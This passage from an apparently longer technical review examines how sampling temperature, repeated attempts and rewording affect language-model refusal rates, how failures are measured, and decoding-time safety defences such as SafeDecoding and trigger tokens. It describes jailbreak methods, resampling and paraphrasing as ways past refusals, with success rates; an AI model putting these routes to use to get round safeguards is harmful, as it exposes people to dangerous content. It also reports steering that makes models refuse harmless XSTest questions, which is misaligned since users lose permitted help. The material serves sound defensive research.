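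These ranges exaggerate the contrast because they compare extreme models with moderate settings. Some models had little or no refusal training, and neither Xie and colleagues nor Fraser and colleagues tested temperatures above 0.7. Most scores also come from a single response to each prompt. A fairer comparison would use models with similar safety training and include the higher temperatures that users can select.

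Settings look more important on that comparison. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 gave unsafe answers to between 3.4 and 5.5 per cent of the SORRY-Bench prompts, and the three instruction-tuned stages of OLMo 3 ranged from 3.0 to 5.3 per cent. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.3 increased the rate for one of the OLMo 3 stages by 4.9 percentage points, more than the gap between any two models in either group. The same model gave unsafe answers to at most 6.4 per cent of the 1,200 hazardous prompts in AILuminate at temperatures up to 1, but to 14.1 per cent at 1.3.

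Training explains most of the difference between a model that refuses and one that doesn't. But an operator can still make a well-trained model noticeably less safe by raising the temperature above 1.

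## How the way failures are counted decides the verdict

Findings on the effect of sampling settings differ partly because studies measure similar behaviour in different ways. Studies that find a large effect tend to measure whether a model ever fails on a prompt it normally refuses, while those that find a small effect tend to measure how often it fails on average, so both findings can be true of the same model.

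### One attempt or many

Suppose that a model fails to refuse a certain prompt with probability q each time someone sends it. The chance that it refuses once is 1 − q. If the attempts are independent, the chance that it refuses n times in a row is (1 − q)^n, so

P(at least one failure in n attempts) = 1 − (1 − q)^n

If q is 0.03, the chance of at least one failure is 3 per cent in one attempt, 26 per cent in ten and 95 per cent in 100. The developer could accurately report that the model refuses this prompt 97 per cent of the time, even though an attacker could expect to get past it within 100 tries.

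The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that q stays the same. This is reasonable if each attempt is a new conversation with a new seed. It fails if attempts share a seed or if the user rewords the request. It also fails if the attempts are made in one conversation, because each response then depends on the model's earlier refusals.

The formula can also overstate the any-of-n rate when q varies between prompts, as it did for Qwen2.5 in the tests by Howard and colleagues. If a model always answers three prompts in 100 and never answers the other 97, its average failure rate is 3 per cent. Ten attempts at each prompt still produce failures on only three prompts, while the formula gives 26. Putting the average failure rate into the formula gives the highest any-of-n rate that this average allows. The true rate may be far lower, and finding it requires sampling each prompt many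 times.

### Steady averages and unsteady answers

Some researchers instead count flips, which are prompts whose label changes between runs. If there are two possible labels and a prompt gets one of them with probability q, the chance that it flips at least once in n runs is 1 − q^n − (1 − q)^n. When q is 0.1, this is 18 per cent in two runs, 41 per cent in five and 88 per cent in 20. A flip rate therefore depends heavily on the number of runs. It also counts changes between refusal and answer equally in either direction.

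This helps explain an odd result in Larsen's study. Over 20 runs, 18 to 28 per cent of the 876 prompts changed label. Labels were least stable at temperature 1, but full compliance was also lowest there, at 3.0 per cent. Larsen suggests that the models may have produced less coherent text at that temperature, which is possible because the experiment used no truncation. Many label changes also didn't involve full compliance, since going from a refusal to a partial answer counts as a change.

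The results for the four models show that consistency and safety are separate properties.

| Model | Prompts that changed label | Responses that refused |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26.3% | 81.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 27.7% | 92.5% |

Gemma was the most consistent model but refused least often. Qwen3 changed its label on the most prompts but refused by far the most often. Someone choosing between them on flip rate alone would pick Gemma, which helps more with harmful requests.

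Flips still matter for testing because the label of a single response can differ from the overall label from many samples. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen found that the two labels agreed 98.7 per cent of the time under greedy decoding and 90.3 per cent at temperature 1.

Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, found the same pattern on a larger scale. They tested nine models at six temperatures from 0 to 1 and at three levels of numerical precision, because operators often store a model's parameters less precisely to save memory. Six judge models labelled about 322,000 responses from 161 configurations. Decision flips reached 53.0 per cent at temperature 1, even where the average rate of harmful responses changed only modestly. This maximum comes from the models that were most vulnerable to begin with, so it is not a good estimate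 for a typical model. Prasad and Pal recommend that claims about safety at higher temperatures include a measure of stability over several samples.

### Ten thousand attempts

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled many more responses per request in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They gave five open-weight chat models the 313 harmful requests in StrongReject, without any jailbreak. For each request, they generated one greedy response and 10,000 at temperature 1. A judge model scored each response from 0 to 1, and a response scoring at least 0.75 counted as harmful. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful response.

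| Model | One greedy response | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The two columns differ in both the decoding method and the number of attempts, so temperature alone does not explain the increase. The 74.0 per cent figure also does not mean that a sampled response from Llama 3.1 is likely to be harmful, because a request that produces a harmful response once in 10,000 samples, on average, has a 63 per cent chance of counting towards it.

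The number of attempts can change which model looks safer. Angell and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B initially gave harmful responses to fewer requests than Qwen2.5 7B, but that the order reversed after 1,000 samples per request.

With 10,000 responses per request, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000 would make 63 per cent of requests appear to fail, even for a perfect model. The OLMo result suggests that the judge's error rate is lower. For 82 per cent of requests, the judge found nothing harmful in any of OLMo's 10,000 responses, which would be very unlikely if its error rate were much above one in 50,000. At that rate, errors would make about 18 per cent of requests appear to fail, well below the 74 per cent for Llama 3.1. But the judge could make more mistakes with one model's refusals than with another's, so its error rate for Llama 3.1 may be higher.

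Truncation could also change these figures. Angell and colleagues report the sampling temperature for this experiment but no top-p or top-k setting. If they sampled from the full distribution, some of the harmful responses may have depended on a token that an ordinary cut-off would remove, as top-p at 0.95 removed "Sure" in the earlier invented example.

However, a rare response can consist entirely of fairly likely tokens. Ten successive tokens with a probability of 0.4 each have a combined probability of about 0.0001, but each would likely survive most ordinary truncation settings. Rescaling the remaining probabilities would then make the response slightly more likely. Determining how much of the risk a cut-off would remove therefore requires the probabilities of the individual tokens.

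In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B at temperature 0.8, with top-k at 40 and top-p at 0.9. With one response per request, none of their three evaluation methods found a failure. With 100 responses, a model judge found a failure on half of the requests. The sampling settings were close to the defaults of ordinary software, but the model is old and the researchers did not check this judge against human labels.

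Generating 10,000 responses to every request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues also used importance sampling, a standard method for estimating rare events. They sampled from a deliberately less safe version of the model, where harmful responses are common, and corrected for the difference. A response that is 100 times as probable in the unsafe version as in the original counts as a hundredth of a response. The corrected estimates matched those from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

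This let them test how much q changes when someone rewords a request. A language model wrote 25 paraphrases of each request, none of them designed to get past refusals. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama 3.1's estimated probability of a harmful response was about one in eight million for the original wording and 28 per cent for the worst paraphrase. This is one of the larger changes, but changes of several orders of magnitude were common enough that a single wording is a poor guide to how a model handles a topic. Rewording a request a few times may be more likely to produce a harmful response than repeating it thousands of times.

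### Risk across a whole service

A company that runs a popular model has to consider many users sending different requests, most of them only once. If request i has a failure probability of q_i, then

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − q_1)(1 − q_2) … (1 − q_n)

A million requests, each with a one-in-a-million probability of failure, would produce one failure on average, with a 63 per cent chance of at least one. In practice, a few requests with a high probability of failure usually account for much of the risk, and a small test may not include any of them.

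Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict that risk from a small test. They found that the highest q in a set of requests grows with the size of the set. If Q is that highest probability and n is the number of requests, −log(−log Q) rises roughly in a straight line with log n. They fitted the line to the ten riskiest requests in the test and extended it to larger n.

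They tried this with requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models from 2024 and the corresponding base models. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest q among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and too low 34 per cent of the time. This accuracy is useful for planning but not enough to certify that a model is safe.

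The forecasts also depend on users sending the same kinds of requests as the testers. In most of the experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of a particular harmful sentence or keyword, which takes much less computation than sampling responses and judging them. But a model can give the same help in other words, and a forecast based on the model's raw probabilities would overstate the risk from any sentence that truncation makes impossible.

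One failure in a million hardly matters when the request is for song lyrics, so an average is the sensible measure. But if the instructions could help someone kill many people, a single failure may be enough, and the any-of-n rate is closer to what a developer needs to know.

### Net change on harmful requests

Studies also disagree because of which prompts they include. Let a be the share of harmful prompts that a model refuses under greedy decoding, L the share of responses to those prompts that stop being refusals under sampling, and G the share of responses to the remaining prompts that become refusals. The refusal rate under sampling is then

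a(1 − L) + (1 − a)G

A study that includes only prompts the model already refuses sets a to 1, so it leaves out the refusals gained.

Howard and colleagues' results for WildJailbreak show the size of the difference. The next table compares greedy decoding with direct sampling at temperature 2. The second column covers every prompt the model refused under greedy decoding, and the other columns use WildJailbreak's own labels for harmful and harmless prompts.

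| Model | Greedy refusals lost | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 16.0% | 88.3% → 78.7% | 91.9% → 84.7% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 13.7% | 85.0% → 78.6% | 88.3% → 89.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.9% | 73.7% → 71.9% | 94.2% → 93.0% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 5.1% | 76.9% → 75.7% | 93.8% → 94.4% |

Gemma 4 12B lost 5.1 per cent of its greedy refusals, but its refusal rate on harmful prompts fell by only 1.2 percentage points. If it lost refusals of harmful and harmless prompts at the same rate, the formula gives a G of about 12 per cent. In that case, a given sample was more than twice as likely to change the outcome for a harmful prompt that the model had answered under greedy decoding as for one it had refused.

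For Qwen3.8, by contrast, the net fall is 9.6 points. Gibberish counts as a failure in both of the last two columns, but it made up at most 7.2 per cent of the responses, so at least 2.4 points of the fall must come from coherent responses that didn't refuse.

The loss of refusals can be very small at ordinary sampling settings, even when a study includes only refused prompts. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reduced the precision of the temporary memory that four models use while generating text, and measured the share of earlier refusals each model lost. Switching from greedy decoding to a temperature of 0.6 with top-p at 0.9 raised that share by at most 0.3 percentage points, and lowered it by 4.7 for one model. Those settings keep sampling fairly close to greedy decoding, so selecting only refused prompts exaggerates the loss less.

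### Gibberish and mistaken judges

Suppose 100 responses to harmful prompts consist of 80 refusals, 10 harmful answers and 10 pieces of gibberish. The failure rate is 20 per cent if gibberish counts as a failure to refuse, 10 per cent if it counts as safe, and 11 per cent if researchers leave it out. If a higher temperature turned every response into gibberish, the failure rate would be 100 per cent under the first rule and 0 per cent under the second, and the third would give no result because there would be no responses left to count. For questions about harm, it makes most sense to report gibberish separately, since it is neither a working refusal nor a useful answer.

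Keyword matching is particularly unreliable on gibberish, because a garbled response rarely contains "I'm sorry" and so counts as a failure. In the experiment with 100 responses per request, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues counted failures on all 50 requests using keyword matching and on 25 using the model judge. Some of the responses were incoherent or unrelated to the request.

Even the lower figure is sensitive to small judging errors. If a judge wrongly flagged 0.7 per cent of refusals at random, about half of the requests would have at least one false alarm in 100 samples, even if the model never failed. A judge may therefore be accurate enough to measure an average rate but not an any-of-n rate. Researchers can reduce this problem by having people check the flagged responses, which are usually few.

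Model judges can also change their verdict for reasons unrelated to the response. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested four judges with reworded versions of their instructions. Depending on the judge, 18 to 43 per cent of the changed verdicts were on clear-cut cases where the rewording didn't change the instructions' meaning, so the difficulty of borderline cases can't explain those changes.

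A judge is a language model with its own sampling settings. In *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, Tamba (2026) found that an open-source safety test from Japan's AI Safety Institute did not set its judge's temperature, so the judge ran at the provider's default of 1. Over 20 identical runs, verdicts on some borderline items disagreed up to about half the time. Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the disagreement, but verdicts on one or two of seven borderline items still changed, even with top-k at 1. Some newer models don't let users set the temperature, so a tester who uses one as a judge may have to repeat each judgment and report how often the verdicts disagree.

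### Changes at temperature 0

Serving software processes requests in groups called batches, which is one source of the rounding differences that affect greedy decoding. The size of a batch can change the order in which the processor adds numbers, and this can change the rounded result. If two tokens have almost equal logits, that difference can change which one greedy decoding picks, and the rest of the response then follows from a different token.

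Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, tested whether batch conditions affect refusals. Across three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, 0.51 per cent of the automatic labels on safety prompts changed with the batch conditions. A manual review of 63 apparent changes found that only 17 were real. Most of the others were scoring errors, such as counting a reworded refusal as a change. The corrected rate was about 0.16 per cent.

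Kadadekar then reran 55 of the cases in which a label had changed. Standard vLLM reproduced 22 of the changes, while a setting that makes the calculations independent of the batch reproduced none, which is good evidence that batching caused those 22. In a wider test of 15 models, 159 changes went from compliance to refusal and 81 went the other way, so this noise doesn't consistently make models less safe.

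These effects are too small to explain the losses at temperature 2, but they matter when a study reports a difference of a point or less. Larsen's baseline contains similar noise. For Qwen2.5, 81 prompts changed label at temperature 0, and Larsen attributes at least nine of those changes to the judge alone. Repeating the greedy runs and judging the same responses twice would show how much of an apparent sampling effect is measurement noise.

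## The view that decoding should favour safe words

When a model answers a harmful request, it has usually assigned some probability to refusing. Several groups of researchers argue that decoding software should use this. Truncation can only remove tokens, but the same software could also make the words that begin a refusal more likely, without retraining the model.

The idea comes from earlier work on toxic text, when few language models had any training to refuse. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, fine-tuned two extra copies of GPT-2 on online comments. The "expert" learned from comments that no human rater had marked as toxic, and the "anti-expert" from comments that at least half the raters had marked. At each step, the software adds the difference between their logits to the logits of the ordinary model:

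z′ = z + α(z⁺ − z⁻)

Here z is a token's logit in the ordinary model, z⁺ and z⁻ are its logits in the expert and anti-expert, and α sets the strength of the adjustment. The formula multiplies each token's probability by (p⁺/p⁻)^α, where p⁺ and p⁻ are its probabilities under the expert and anti-expert, then rescales the results to sum to 1. With α at 2, the value they used, a token that is twice as probable under the expert as under the anti-expert gets four times its original weight before rescaling.

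A ratio like this can promote absurd tokens, as in ordinary contrastive decoding. Liu and colleagues therefore apply top-p to the ordinary model first, then apply the ratio only to the tokens that remain.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 harmless prompts, with 25 continuations of each. GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 52 per cent of the prompts, and steering reduced this to 13 per cent. The steered text scored somewhat lower on an automatic measure of fluency, but human raters saw no difference from ordinary GPT-2. Liu and colleagues warn that people could use the technique to generate hateful text. Similar arithmetic can also make a model refuse less.

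### SafeDecoding

*SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) applied this approach to jailbreaks. In an attack on Vicuna 7B, "Sure" became by far the most probable first token, but "I", "Sorry" and "As" still ranked high enough among the top candidates that a moderate increase in their probabilities could put one of them first.

The push comes from a copy of the model with extra safety training. Xu and colleagues collected 36 harmful requests, had the original model respond to them, and used GPT-4 to discard any response that didn't refuse. They then fine-tuned the copy on the refusals. When a user sends a request, the software chooses each of the first few tokens as follows:

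1. The original model and the safe copy each compute a next-token distribution for the same text.
2. The software lists the k most probable tokens from each model and keeps the tokens that appear on both lists. It increases k until at least c tokens overlap, and these become the candidate set.
3. It gives each candidate the score p + α(p_safe − p), where p is the token's probability in the original model and p_safe is its probability in the safe copy.
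4. It rescales the scores and picks a token.

After m tokens, the original model continues alone with the developer's preferred decoding method. Xu and colleagues set m to 2, c to 5 and α to 3, and used greedy decoding for the rest of the response.

The table shows an invented example for the first token of a response to a jailbreak.

| Token | Original model | Safe copy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
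| Sure | 0.70 | 0.02 | −1.34 |
| Here | 0.12 | 0.01 | −0.21 |
| I | 0.08 | 0.80 | 2.24 |
| Sorry | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| As | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

For "I", the calculation is 0.08 + 3 × (0.80 − 0.08) = 2.24. The scores aren't probabilities, and some are negative, but greedy decoding only has to pick the token with the highest score. That token is "I", so the response begins with it.

SafeDecoding's ability to produce a refusal depends on how it builds its candidate set. If it first applied top-p at 0.8 to the original model, as DExperts does, only "Sure" and "Here" would remain, and steering could not bring back a refusal.

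With α at 3, the score equals 3p_safe − 2p. An α of 1 would reproduce the safe copy's probabilities, so an α of 3 moves three times as far from the original model in the same direction. This can exaggerate small differences between the models. Suppose that, for a harmless question, "Sure" has a probability of 0.60 in the original model and 0.40 in the safe copy, while "I" has 0.05 and 0.30. Either model alone would probably start with "Sure". But "Sure" scores 0 and "I" scores 0.80, so the response starts with "I", which may or may not lead to a refusal.

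The original tests of SafeDecoding used models from 2023 and are now mainly of historical interest. Six kinds of jailbreak succeeded against Vicuna 40 to 100 per cent of the time without a defence, and 0 to 9 per cent of the time with SafeDecoding. Against Llama 2 7B, the most effective attack succeeded 32 per cent of the time without a defence, and no attack succeeded more than 4 per cent of the time with SafeDecoding. Scores on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of general usefulness, fell from 6.70 to 6.63 for Vicuna and from 6.38 to 6.07 for Llama 2.

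Xu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the response contained none of a list of refusal phrases. This measure favours a method that works by making such phrases more likely. However, the improvement goes beyond wording. GPT-4 also rated the responses for harm on a five-point scale, and for the two attacks that had always worked on Vicuna, the average rating fell from 4.7 to 1.12 and from 3.62 to 1.08.

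Later tests on newer models were less favourable to SafeDecoding. When Gu and colleagues ran it on Qwen2.5 7B, PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request, still succeeded 50 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent without a defence. The success rate of ReNeLLM, an attack that hides the request inside a different task, fell only from 96 to 82 per cent. On Gemma 2 9B, SafeDecoding often ended the response before producing any meaningful text, so Gu and colleagues could not score it.

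### Steering without a second model

One objection to SafeDecoding is that it requires training and running a second model. Another is that this model is a copy trained on the original's own refusals, so it may not become very safe if the original rarely refuses.

A single model can supply both sides of the contrast if it runs with two different system prompts. *ROSE Doesn't Do That* (2024) uses hand-written prompts and subtracts the logits the model produces under a prompt that encourages harmful answers. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Contrasting Safe and Harmful Distributions*, train the prompts instead, in a method called adversarial contrastive decoding. These "soft" prompts consist of adjustable numbers fed to the model in place of words. Training pushes one prompt towards making the model refuse harmful requests and the other towards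 making it answer everything, while both should still lead to normal answers to harmless requests.

The software then computes, for every token in the response,

z′ = z_S − α z_A

where z_S is the logit under the safe prompt and z_A is the logit under the adversarial one. Zhang and colleagues recommend an α of 0.4 or 0.5. Training used responses to only 200 requests and took less than three minutes per model, according to Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Contrastive Decoding*, an earlier version of the same work.

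Across seven models and five collections of harmful requests, the average share of harmless responses rose from 71 per cent with an ordinary safety prompt to 92 per cent with the trained pair. Hand-written opposite prompts reached 84 per cent. The largest gain, from 50 to 92 per cent, was for an "uncensored" version of Llama 2 whose fine-tuning data contained no safety examples.

The uncensored model also shows the weakness of a safe copy that learns from the original's refusals. On AdvBench, SafeDecoding reached 80 per cent and the trained prompts reached 96 per cent. On HarmfulQA, another collection of harmful questions, they reached 69 and 95 per cent.

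Models with thorough refusal training had much less to gain. The ordinary chat versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 already gave harmless responses 98 to 100 per cent of the time, and steering brought every score to 100. These tests used plain requests. Zhao and colleagues separately tested two jailbreaks on Mistral 7B and report that harmless responses rose from 21 to 75 per cent for one attack and from 44 to 96 per cent for the other.

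Subtracting adversarial logits is not enough to make a model safe. When Zhang and colleagues ran the uncensored Llama 2 with no system prompt instead of the safe prompt, and still subtracted the adversarial logits, only 15 to 19 per cent of its responses were harmless. They attribute this to a weak contrast between the two sets of logits, since the model is unsafe with or without the adversarial prompt.

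Gu and colleagues have a simpler method. They count the first tokens in a model's refusals, and the software draws the first token of every response from those tokens, in proportion to the counts. The model then generates the rest as usual. They call this first token a safety trigger token. It was "I" in every refusal they collected from Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, and in 87.5 per cent of those from Llama 2.

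The software starts every response with the token "I", whether the prompt is harmful or not. The method can still give helpful answers because they can begin with "I" too. Gu and colleagues use only one token because a longer opening, such as "I cannot", would constrain the response too much.

The next table shows how often three attacks succeeded in their tests, without a defence and with the forced token.

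| Model | PAIR | DeepInception | ReNeLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 88% → 6% | 100% → 6% | 100% → 46% |
| Llama 2 7B | 18% → 0% | 10% → 8% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78% → 34% | 84% → 38% | 96% → 38% |

DeepInception and ReNeLLM both place the request inside an invented scenario. ReNeLLM remains fairly effective against two of the models, perhaps because the model never recognizes the disguised request as harmful, so "I" becomes the first word of a helpful answer. Gu and colleagues also measured success by matching refusal phrases. For each model, they had two people check 50 responses that this method had counted as harmless, and none continued with harmful content.

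### Steering beyond the opening

Forcing the first token or steering the first two leaves the rest of the response to the original model, which can then reverse a refusal. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that in 31 of 250 responses (12 per cent), a model using SafeDecoding first rejected a harmful request and then agreed to it, although they call such cases rare.

Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025), in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, tested a related weakness by starting each response with 10 to 40 tokens of a harmful answer. They also proposed a method that steers the whole response using a small model, the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama, which they had trained to break off harmful answers. The small model can come from a different family than the large one, but the two must share a vocabulary.

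The method builds on speculative sampling, a standard way to speed up text generation. A small model quickly drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all at once, which is faster than generating them one by one. The software keeps the drafted tokens that come before the first one to fail the check.

Wang and colleagues noticed that the share of accepted tokens gives a clue about the request. On a harmless question, both models tend to answer, so the software accepts many of the drafts. After a jailbreak, the large model tends to comply while the small one tends to refuse, and it accepts fewer. They call this share the match ratio and compute it for each block of b tokens:

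β = (accepted draft tokens in the block) / b

When the ratio is high, the software limits the candidates to tokens that appear on both models' top-token lists and gives the small model little weight. If none of the large model's few most probable tokens is on both lists, it uses the large model's own top tokens instead. When the ratio is low, the candidates are all the tokens on either list, so a refusal opening can qualify even if the large model ranks it low. The scores use the same formula as SafeDecoding. For the Llama models, α starts at 0.3 when the ratio is high and 0.8 when it is low, so the result is a blend of the two models.

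The table shows how often the models gave a harmful response after 10 supplied tokens.

| Model | No defence | SafeDecoding | Small safe model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 33.0% | 33.9% | 3.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 25.2% | 25.2% | 3.3% |
| Vicuna 7B | 68.2% | 64.6% | 10.9% |

SafeDecoding made almost no difference. Its safe copy was trained only on ordinary refusals, which begin at the first word, and SafeDecoding steers only the first two tokens after the supplied text. With 40 supplied tokens, the small safe model was somewhat less effective, at 8 to 15 per cent, but still far better than no defence. Tests that supply harmful text, including this one, are more relevant to deliberate attacks than to unlucky sampling.

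Because the small model steers every token, it also influences tokens that have nothing to do with safety. TinyLlama is very poor at maths, and steering with it lowered the GSM8K score of Llama 2 13B from 32.3 to 26.5 and that of the 7B version from 15.9 to 13.7. SafeDecoding lowered both scores by only about one point, but it reduced Vicuna's score from 24.6 to 15.5, whereas steering with the small safe model reduced it to 22.4. Wang and colleagues tested no model larger than 13 billion parameters. The loss may be greater in a larger model, since the gap in ability between it and TinyLlama would be wider.

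*SafeInfer* (Banerjee, Layek and colleagues, 2024) also acts beyond the opening of the response, and it changes the model's internal activity as well as its probabilities. The researchers show the model examples of harmful questions with safe answers and record the average activity of selected attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. The method adds a scaled version of this pattern to the model's internal state while the model reads and responds to a request. To change the probabilities, it then subtracts a distribution derived partly from a second copy of the model that was fine-tuned on harmful answers.

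On HEx-PHI, the collection of 330 harmful instructions that Qi and colleagues also used, the method reduced unsafe responses from 49 to 4 per cent for Llama 2 7B. Most of the reduction came from the subtraction, which alone lowered the rate to 5 per cent, while the internal change alone lowered it to 24 per cent. Mistral 7B improved much less, from 59 to 35 per cent.

The starting figure for Llama 2 is surprising because Xu and colleagues reported a rate of only 2 per cent for the same model on the same collection. The difference probably comes from the scoring. Xu and colleagues looked for refusal phrases, whereas Banerjee and colleagues used a much broader test, in which GPT-4 decided whether a response raised ethical concerns. The reduction within each study is therefore more informative than a comparison of the studies' final rates.

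### Time and memory

The extra cost varies a great deal between methods, partly because some steer only the opening.

| Method | What it adds | Tokens it affects | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDecoding | copy tuned for safety | first two | 3–7% more time per token |
| Adversarial contrastive decoding | two trained prompts | all | two inputs for each token |
| SafeInfer | internal pattern and a copy tuned on harmful answers | all | a second model for each token |
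| Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding | small safe model | all | 8–29% less time per token |
| Trigger token | list of refusal openings | first | 2% more time per token |

The speculative method is faster than ordinary generation with the large model alone, and the speedup is greatest on the 13-billion-parameter model. The objection that steering needs a compute-heavy second model is therefore weak as a general claim. But a company that already uses speculative sampling would see a smaller speedup, and perhaps none, because the safety steering changes which drafts the software accepts.

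A company also has to prepare a new safe copy or pair of prompts for each model it releases. The trigger token needs the least preparation, but like the other methods, it requires control of the decoding software, so only the provider can add it to a closed model.

### Effects on harmless requests

Howard and colleagues object that methods such as SafeDecoding and SafeInfer alter the model's output for every prompt, even harmless ones. The usual reply is that the two distributions being contrasted should be nearly the same for a harmless request. In SafeDecoding, p_safe − p is then close to zero, so the probabilities hardly change.

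This reply depends on how closely they agree, especially on requests that only sound dangerous. Three studies tested Llama 2 7B on XSTest, and the table shows the share of XSTest's safe questions that the model refused.

| Study | No steering | SafeDecoding | Study's own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banerjee and colleagues | 17.8% | 80.3% | 20.1% |
| Wang and colleagues, model judge | 20.0% | 28.4% | 20.8% |
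| Wang and colleagues, phrase matching | 26.8% | 65.6% | 30.4% |
| Gu and colleagues | 41.2% | – | 42.4% |

SafeDecoding increased refusals in every comparison, by between 8 and 62 points. Differences in how refusals were counted explain part of this range, as the two rows from Wang and colleagues show. They found a refusal phrase in about 66 per cent of SafeDecoding's responses, but their judge classified only 28 per cent as refusals. Many responses must have contained an apology or a warning and then answered the question, which is annoying for the user but less serious than a refusal. The 80 per cent figure deserves less weight because Banerjee and colleagues' description of how they counted refusals seems to contain an error.

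The rival methods look much better, but the inventors of each method reported its result in the last column. Llama 2 is also unusually cautious, which leaves less room for steering to make it worse. On Gemma 2, the forced token raised refusals on XSTest from 12.0 to 20.8 per cent. Gu and colleagues describe refusal rates under their method as nearly comparable to those without a defence, which is fair for Llama 2 but not for Gemma 2.

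Steering can also make answers worse. Gu and colleagues had GPT-4 rate Llama 2's responses to 800 ordinary instructions. The average was 4.11 out of 5 without a defence, 4.05 with the forced token and 3.56 with SafeDecoding. Xu and colleagues had found a much smaller loss on the same benchmark, from 4.45 to 4.32.

A forced "I" is especially awkward when the output has to follow a strict format, because a program that needs data or code as input can't use a reply that begins with a sentence. Gu and colleagues suggest removing the introduction automatically. They did this in their coding tests, but the share of programming problems solved still fell from 72 to 63 per cent for Qwen2.5 and from 59 to 52 per cent for Gemma 2. They call these losses extremely marginal, but a drop of nine percentage points would matter to a programmer. Accuracy on 200 maths problems did not change for either model.

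Zhang and colleagues report that their trained prompts caused little loss of usefulness. On 100 general instructions, two models did no worse with the prompts than without them. The third, Guanaco 7B, saw its win rate against an older OpenAI model fall from 92 to 85 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. But they measured usefulness with general instructions and factual questions, which don't show whether the method makes a model refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

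### Steering under random sampling

Most of this evidence comes from greedy decoding, although Howard and colleagues have since tried SafeDecoding at high temperature on one model. Researchers designed these methods to stop jailbreaks, in which the most likely response is harmful. Sampling causes a different problem when a model that would normally refuse occasionally draws a token that leads it to comply.

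In principle, steering should also help with this, since it can make an already likely refusal even more likely. Forcing the first token has a stronger effect at that position, because the response then can't open with "Sure" at any temperature. For the other methods, the result can depend on details that don't matter under greedy decoding.

Xu and colleagues found that attacks on SafeDecoding succeeded slightly more often as top-p increased, because sampling could pick harmful tokens that steering had made less likely but not removed. The size of this risk depends on how the software turns scores into probabilities. In the earlier invented example of a model that nearly always refuses, "I" had a probability of 0.90, "Sorry" 0.05, "Sure" 0.03 and "Here" 0.01. Suppose a safe copy gives them probabilities of 0.96, 0.03, 0.005 and 0.002. With α at 3, "I" scores 1.08 and the other three score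 slightly below zero. If the software sets negative scores to zero, the response always begins with "I".

Applying a softmax to the scores instead gives a very different result, because a softmax is designed for logits, which can be far apart, and these scores differ by only about 1. With one stray token as the fifth candidate, "Sure" and "Here" would together have a 28 per cent chance of being chosen, compared with 4 per cent without any steering. A method that improves safety under greedy decoding could therefore weaken it under random sampling.

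Adversarial contrastive decoding has a similar problem. When both prompts produce the same logits, the formula multiplies them by 1 − α. With α at 0.5, this halves the logits, which is the same as setting the temperature to 2. Zhao and colleagues avoided the effect by using greedy decoding. Anyone sampling with this formula would need to lower the temperature to compensate, or answers to harmless questions would become noticeably more random.

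The arithmetic in DExperts avoids both problems. It works on logits, so it needs no conversion from scores, and it leaves the distribution unchanged when the two helper models agree. If the software in the invented example added three times the difference between the safe copy's log-probabilities and the original model's, the chance of "Sure" or "Here" would fall from 4 per cent to about 0.02 per cent.

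## The view that decoding should keep the model's own refusal

Steering methods such as SafeDecoding make a model more likely to refuse than training alone did. Howard and colleagues argue that refusal policy shouldn't be set during decoding. A company that wants a stricter policy can change the training or add a moderation system. On this view, decoding software only has to keep random sampling from overturning a refusal the model would otherwise give.

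One argument for such a limited role is that existing steering methods often change responses that needed no correction, as Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*.

The worry that chance decides whether a model refuses appeared earlier in *thoughts on refusing harmful requests to large language*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. The post proposes training the model to start every refusal with a special marker, which the software removes before the user sees the text. The software can read the marker's probability and refuse whenever it passes a threshold. The threshold could depend on the stakes, for example 50 per cent for a racist joke and 1 per cent for bomb instructions. Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) developed a similar method in *Refusal Tokens*, using a trained refusal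 token and an adjustable threshold.

Those proposals need a specially trained model, but refusal-gated decoding, which Howard and colleagues introduced, works with an ordinary chat model because it checks how the greedy response begins.

### How refusal-gated decoding works

Before sampling anything, the software runs a short greedy test, called a probe:

1. The model reads the prompt, and the software keeps the results of that computation in memory.
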